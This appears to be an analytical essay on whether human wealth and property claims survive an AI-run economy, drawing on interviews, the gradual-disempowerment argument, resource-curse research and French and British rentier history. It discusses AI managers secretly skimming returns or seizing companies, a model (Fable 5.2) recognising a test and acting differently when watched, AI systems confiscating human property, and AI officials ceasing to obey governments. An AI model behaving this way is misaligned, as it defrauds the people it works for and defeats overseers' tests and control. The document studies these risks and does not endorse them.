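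To estimate how serious the problem is at present, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates imply little diversion and only one possible outcome. He rightly treats this as exploratory, because the models may understate how much they would divert.

Market discipline also requires that agents care about profit. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish faithful machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants spread until the whole economy is AI producing more AI and human consumption falls to zero. Pinter holds the agents' goals fixed, which leaves out this kind of selection. That seems reasonable over a few years, but over many generations of AI systems such selection could be the main danger.

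### From 77 hours to 30 years

Short trials can mislead even about profit. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a Stockholm café, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its success after two weeks. Some of the early customers may have come out of curiosity. In September, a visitor to the company's AI-run shop in San Francisco found no customers there, and the shop was losing money fast.

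Loyalty takes longer to test, because the worst betrayals should be rare. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent years, its yearly probability is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the risk of AI managers seizing a company is below 1 per cent a year would therefore take about 300 years without a seizure. Developers could gather that much evidence in one year by having AI managers run 300 companies at once, which would be much harder with human managers. But copies of one model share the same flaws, so their results would not be independent. Even a yearly risk of 1 per cent would add up to a 26 per cent chance of a seizure over a 30-year retirement.

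A manager with $1,000 and an owner who can switch it off has little to gain from disloyalty, but after 30 years AI managers might run most of the economy, and their owners might have nobody else to turn to. No trial has put an AI system in that position, and the system might not believe a simulation of it. In Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, which was often true. The suspicion seems to have made it run the business less well, but a disloyal manager would have reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

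Tests would struggle to detect managers who kept a small share of the returns, even if the managers never suspected they were being tested. If an owner reinvests a 5 per cent return on $1 million for 30 years, the fortune grows to $4.3 million. If the managers secretly keep a tenth of each year's return, it grows to $3.7 million. In a 77-hour trial with the same $1 million, they would take only about $44.

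## Political argument and history: what would keep human claims enforced?

Even with an honest manager, owners keep only *e*, the fraction of their income left after taxes, fraud and seizure. That fraction depends on courts and governments. According to *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay that criticises how economists write about advanced AI, owning something often means that a state or a company keeps a row about it in a database. The row has value because a state can find out who ignores it, has the force to stop them, and is willing to use that force. Most economic models assume these conditions hold.

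### Why AI systems might respect human property

Hanson hopes that AI systems will keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explains why they might. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that published Barnett and colleagues' essay. He wants AI systems with stable goals to be able to own property and refuse unpaid work, so that they would lose something if property became insecure. Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal, the subject of AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), assumes that AI systems would still want to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi doesn't assume this, so his argument could apply even to people who own property but do no work.

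His main example is Alaska, where he puts the value of all property at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take everything and share it out, which would give each of their residents about $3,000. Assadi thinks they refrain because everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose a restaurant stop cleaning its floors. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. (Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations explain only part of this.)

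The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that Alaskans and Russian peasants produced things. Retired humans would not, so taking their property wouldn't discourage any useful work. AI systems could agree to protect only those who contribute, and a working AI would still be protected.

Assadi replies that working AI systems will become obsolete too. An AI that had saved its earnings would then own property but no longer be useful, just like the humans, and would regret having helped set the precedent that the strong may take property from the useless.

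### When would a rule against humans alone be stable?

The fear of being next has to outweigh the gain from theft. Let *s* be the human share of all wealth, so that AI systems own 1 − *s*. If they seize the human part, they own everything, but the precedent adds a probability *p* that stronger systems later take it all from them. On average they gain only if

(1 − *p*) × 1 > 1 − *s*, or more simply *p* < *s*

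| Human share of wealth | How much richer AI owners get by seizing it | Added risk that would deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900% | above 90% |
| 50% | 100% | above 50% |
| 10% | 11% | above 10% |
| 1% | 1% | above 1% |

This leaves out the cost of seizure and assumes that AI owners care only about their average wealth. It supports Beren's view that a small human share is safer in one respect than a large one. However, AI systems would probably be least able to seize anything while humans still held a large share.

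The added risk would also differ between AI systems. Filan imagines a group that does 60 per cent of all work and is as capable as any AI can be. These systems would never be replaced, so for them *p* is close to zero and even a tiny human share is worth taking. Assadi answers that the weaker systems doing the other 40 per cent would become alarmed and demand more for their work. But the strong systems could seize the weaker ones' computers too and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could deter this by threatening to wreck the computers first. Whether that would work depends on how well future owners can guard their hardware, which neither claims to know.

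Filan also notes that people who expect AI to surpass them have a reason to set a good precedent by sparing weaker creatures, yet he is fairly sure that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi replies that animals don't observe any rule against killing, so humans have no bargain with them to break, whereas retired humans would keep their side of one. That difference is real, but the example still suggests that the fear of someday being treated the same way has little effect on people who would have to give up something they enjoy.

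History is less reassuring than Assadi thinks. He argues that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead. But these conquered people were useful as taxpayers or as rulers whom others already obeyed, and retired humans would not be useful in either way.

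The Cherokee are a closer comparison, because settlers wanted their land more than their work. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which might need only a tenth of their land, and give up the rest. The Cherokee adopted it, but settlers stole their land anyway, with Andrew Jackson's approval. Assadi calls this irrational, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States. Yet the settlers' own titles remained secure for generations, so property rules that excluded one group proved stable for everyone else. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi expects AI systems to take human property while respecting each other's, as strong groups have often done to rich but weak ones.

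A rule that targeted only humans would therefore be most stable if AI systems could easily tell which property belonged to humans, did not expect to be replaced, and had no use for human cooperation. Humans could make their property harder to separate from that of AI systems by holding shares in the same companies and keeping money in the same banks. This would help only a little, since a government can still single out particular accounts, as Poland's did with private pensions.

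AI systems also have to own property before they can fear losing it, and thezvi points out that they would then end up with nearly all the capital even if they respected every human title. In the retirement formula, Assadi's proposal would protect *e* at the expense of *W*, humans' assets, at least relative to everyone else's. He accepts this partly because he expects training to stop working. The first AI systems might willingly hand their wages to their creators, but their values would drift as developers and AI systems make new versions over many generations. Filan notes that if training could keep AI systems generous for ever, humans would not need this protection.

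### Would voters keep their share?

Governments already transfer large sums to people who don't work. According to Barnett and colleagues, public social spending in developed countries rose from less than 10 per cent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. They infer that a much richer world would spend even more, and they doubt that the rich could prevent it. They argue that progressive income taxes and large welfare programmes would not exist if wealthy people controlled politics, and research finds that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote.

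Transfers would not have to keep growing as a share of output, since 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger could support everyone. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should in some ways become easier. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they keep working hard, but this reason would disappear in an AI-run economy. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than salaries.

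Social spending rose during a period when governments needed their citizens. In a theory that Trammell and Patel attribute to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise. A government that refused them the vote risked strikes and revolution. In 2021, the researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that if people lose their economic power, they may lose their political power too.

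Barnett and colleagues have a partial answer. Much of the spending goes to elderly and disabled people, whose work governments don't need, so votes evidently matter in their own right. But pensioners vote alongside children and grandchildren who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which nobody does any of these things, so we don't know how much votes would matter there.

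### The intelligence curse

States that live on oil come closest to testing whether governments look after people whose work they don't need. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and a company that needs programmers offers them free meals. If AI supplied the work, the money spent on schools would bring no return. Drago and Laine call the resulting neglect the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

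The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades afterwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

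Norway did not need such a threat. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited from it. The country was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for people in countries like Norway, but not for people in most others.

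The comparison with oil may be too optimistic in another way. Oil states still need people to run the pumps, offices and army, and their rulers know the oil may run out. Neither would be true of a state funded by AI. Drago and Laine therefore expect the incentive to neglect people to be stronger. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

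An autocrat who kept all the income from AI would not reduce the human share. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, is mainly about humanity's collective position rather than inequality between people. If rulers gain nothing by looking after people, it matters little to those people whether the rulers are a family with an oil well or a network of AI systems.

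### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because others need them for production or because they can destroy things. Advanced AI could eliminate the first kind of power while spreading the second widely. For example, a disgruntled worker might threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. Such threats are illegal today, but they regard the ban as a political choice. They hope societies could deliberately preserve enough of such power to give everyone a say in how laws are written, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

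It is hard to see how everyone could have this power safely. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying out such a threat, the world would suffer eight attacks a year on average. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit also objected that engineered diseases kill people but leave computers unharmed, so they would threaten a state less as machines took over its work. He added that if the threat did work, a state would have a strong reason to restrain the people who could make it. A small population kept as brains in vats, he suggests, would be easier to protect than billions of people living freely.

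Suppose people could destroy 5 per cent of output a year, and a pension that kept them content cost 1 per cent. If disarming them cost 3 per cent, an AI-run state would do better to pay the pension. If better surveillance cut the cost of disarming them to half a per cent, the state would do better to disarm them. People's ability to do damage therefore protects them only while removing it costs more than the pension. Drago and Laine expect disarming people to become cheap, because AI could detect almost any serious plot and drones could put down an uprising.

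Assadi is more hopeful, since insurgents have often made it hard for much stronger opponents to win. But most insurgents have been able to hide among people whom the stronger side wanted to govern or put to work. AI systems with neither goal would have less reason to avoid harming those people.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit's objections are part of a larger argument, called "gradual disempowerment", that he and several co-authors published in 2025. It describes people losing control to AI even though no AI ever plots against them, whereas most stories about losing control involve a sudden takeover or a secret plan.

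The argument starts from the claim that AI weakens the two ways people keep an economy, a government or a culture working in their favour. They steer it deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do the work, and an institution that treats its workers badly enough will eventually stop functioning.

A finance ministry might replace its analysts because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Other ministries follow, and a country that refuses falls behind its rivals. Each replacement may be sensible, but it removes someone who could have leaked a document, gone on strike or refused an order. Voters find it harder to understand what their government is doing, and AI systems write more of what voters read about it. The changes reinforce each other. Companies run by AI spend money on political influence, governments write laws that suit those companies, and people get used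 to leaving decisions to machines. Eventually people may be unable to regain control, even though they still hold elections and own shares.

In his comment, Kulveit says human control of a state depends on human officials doing the thinking needed to run it, humans making up its army and police, and people being able to revolt and vote. He expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as the labour share falls. Even voting would have little effect if the AI systems that replaced officials and police stopped obeying elected governments.

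People might also stop wanting to keep their claims. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares humans among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has wishes of her own, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences. Voters who were as easy to persuade might happily give away their property, and the courts would not stop them.

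The argument has several weak points. A voter could have an AI adviser as capable as the ministry's, so people might not understand less than they do now. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and argues that aligned AI could increase people's effective control. Kulveit and his co-authors need to explain why AI systems working for ordinary people would be weaker or less loyal than those working for institutions. One reason may be that institutions could afford more computing.

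The argument for gradual disempowerment also requires many things to go wrong. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises economists' forecasts on similar grounds, calculating that ten assumptions with a 60 per cent chance each of being right would all hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. By the same arithmetic, if permanent disempowerment required five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, it would happen only about a third of the time. That estimate may be too low, because the steps share a cause. If AI can replace analysts, it can probably replace officers and journalists too.

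A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts the prediction but doubts that a peaceful loss of control would necessarily be bad, because AI agents may deserve to inherit the future just as human children do. That could be right, but it leaves open whether AI agents would give humans any of the support that parents usually hope to get from their children in old age.

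### What happened to French and British rentiers

Owners can lose most of their wealth even where courts work and nobody overthrows the government. In 1914 many wealthy French and British families lived on government bonds, rents and foreign shares. Piketty estimated that the value of each country's capital fell from between six and a half and seven years of national income in 1913 to about two and a half years in 1950.

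| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in capital, in years of national income | more than 4 | about 4 |
| Part of this due to physical destruction in the wars | nearly 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Foreign assets before 1914, in years of national income | more than 1 | nearly 2 |
| Rise in consumer prices, 1913–1950 | about 100-fold | about 3-fold |

Physical destruction therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the French loss and almost none of the British one. In Piketty's breakdown, destruction, the loss of foreign assets and very low saving together account for between two thirds and three quarters of the fall. Families sold foreign shares to lend to their governments or to maintain their way of life, and the Bolsheviks refused to repay the bonds that French savers had bought from the tsar. The remaining quarter to a third came from lower prices for houses and shares, at a time when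 governments controlled rents and regulated business.

Piketty's breakdown has no separate figures for taxation and nationalisation. Both contributed indirectly, by leaving owners less to save and making assets less attractive to buyers. The top rate of French income tax rose from 2 per cent under the 1914 law to 72 per cent in 1925. After the Second World War, both countries nationalised their coal mines and electricity companies, mostly with compensation, so owners lost less than the full value of what the state took.

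Inflation also hurt anyone who had lent to the state. This loss does not appear in the fall in national capital, because taxpayers gained whatever bondholders lost. A French widow who received 3,000 francs a year from government bonds in 1913 could buy only as much with that income in 1950 as 30 francs had bought before the war. In Britain, a fixed income lost about two thirds of its purchasing power, even though the government paid every coupon on time.

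These rentiers had much better protection than a retired humanity might have. They voted, sat in parliament and shared a nationality with the people who taxed them, and those who lost everything could look for a job. Most of their losses also went to other people, through cheaper government debt, lower rents and public services, so the human share of wealth never changed. If governments in an AI arms race raised money in the same ways and spent it on machines that later escaped their control, the losses might not go to other people.

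The losses also depended on two enormous wars. *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that Drago and Laine cite, concludes that large reductions in inequality have always come from total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Trammell and Patel think AI might make the world stable enough to end such shocks. Owners' claims would then be much safer than in 1914, but people who owned nothing could not expect a catastrophe to reduce inequality and would depend on taxes instead.

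### Capital that can leave

A claim on taxes is worth only what the state can collect. Workers rarely emigrate over a tax rise, because they care where they live. Owners care much less where their factories are, and though they can't usually move a factory, they can build the next one elsewhere.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing factories where they are but invests all profits from both countries in the low-tax one. The table shows how long it takes until the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, ignoring the taxes themselves and the wear on old machines.

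| Yearly return | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years |
| 18% | 2 years and 5 months |
| 40% | 1 year and 2 months |
| 100% | 7 months |

At today's returns, a government can raise taxes and collect them for most of a decade before the damage becomes obvious. At the returns Korinek and Suh's simulations imply for a fully automated economy, the damage might be obvious within a year. If machines wore out or became obsolete quickly, capital would leave even faster, because owners could install the replacements abroad.

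Governments now have some power over employers, who have to stay where they can find skilled workers. But a robot factory could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel mention international waters and outer space, where no country could tax it.

Large countries can now pressure tax havens because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven stays small today because the size of its economy depends on its population. If machines could do all the work, a haven that attracted most of the world's new capital might outgrow all other economies combined, and could then threaten the countries that tried to punish it.

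thezvi thinks this underrates governments, since powerful states can forbid capital to leave and force weaker ones to cooperate. The difficulty, on this view, is whether voters would still control the powerful states once they had neither economic nor military weight. American states can do much less, because they can't stop money from crossing their borders. A proposed "2026 Billionaires Tax Act" in California would tax gains that owners had not yet realised, including on stakes in start-ups that are hard to sell. It bears directly on AI wealth, much of which consists of such stakes. thezvi expected the people affected to leave, although the same people tolerate high taxes on income. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the plan, and a prediction market cited in *Dos Capital* gave it a 19 per cent chance of raising more than $1 billion.

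Trammell and Patel think a tax on natural resources would be too small to contain inequality, because it can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of world income. But it could still meet many of people's needs. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, resources kept that share, and governments could collect all of it, the tax would raise $750,000 a year for every person on Earth. Because land can't be moved, the tax could stay in place even if the owners of everything else moved away, unless they became strong enough to take the land as well.
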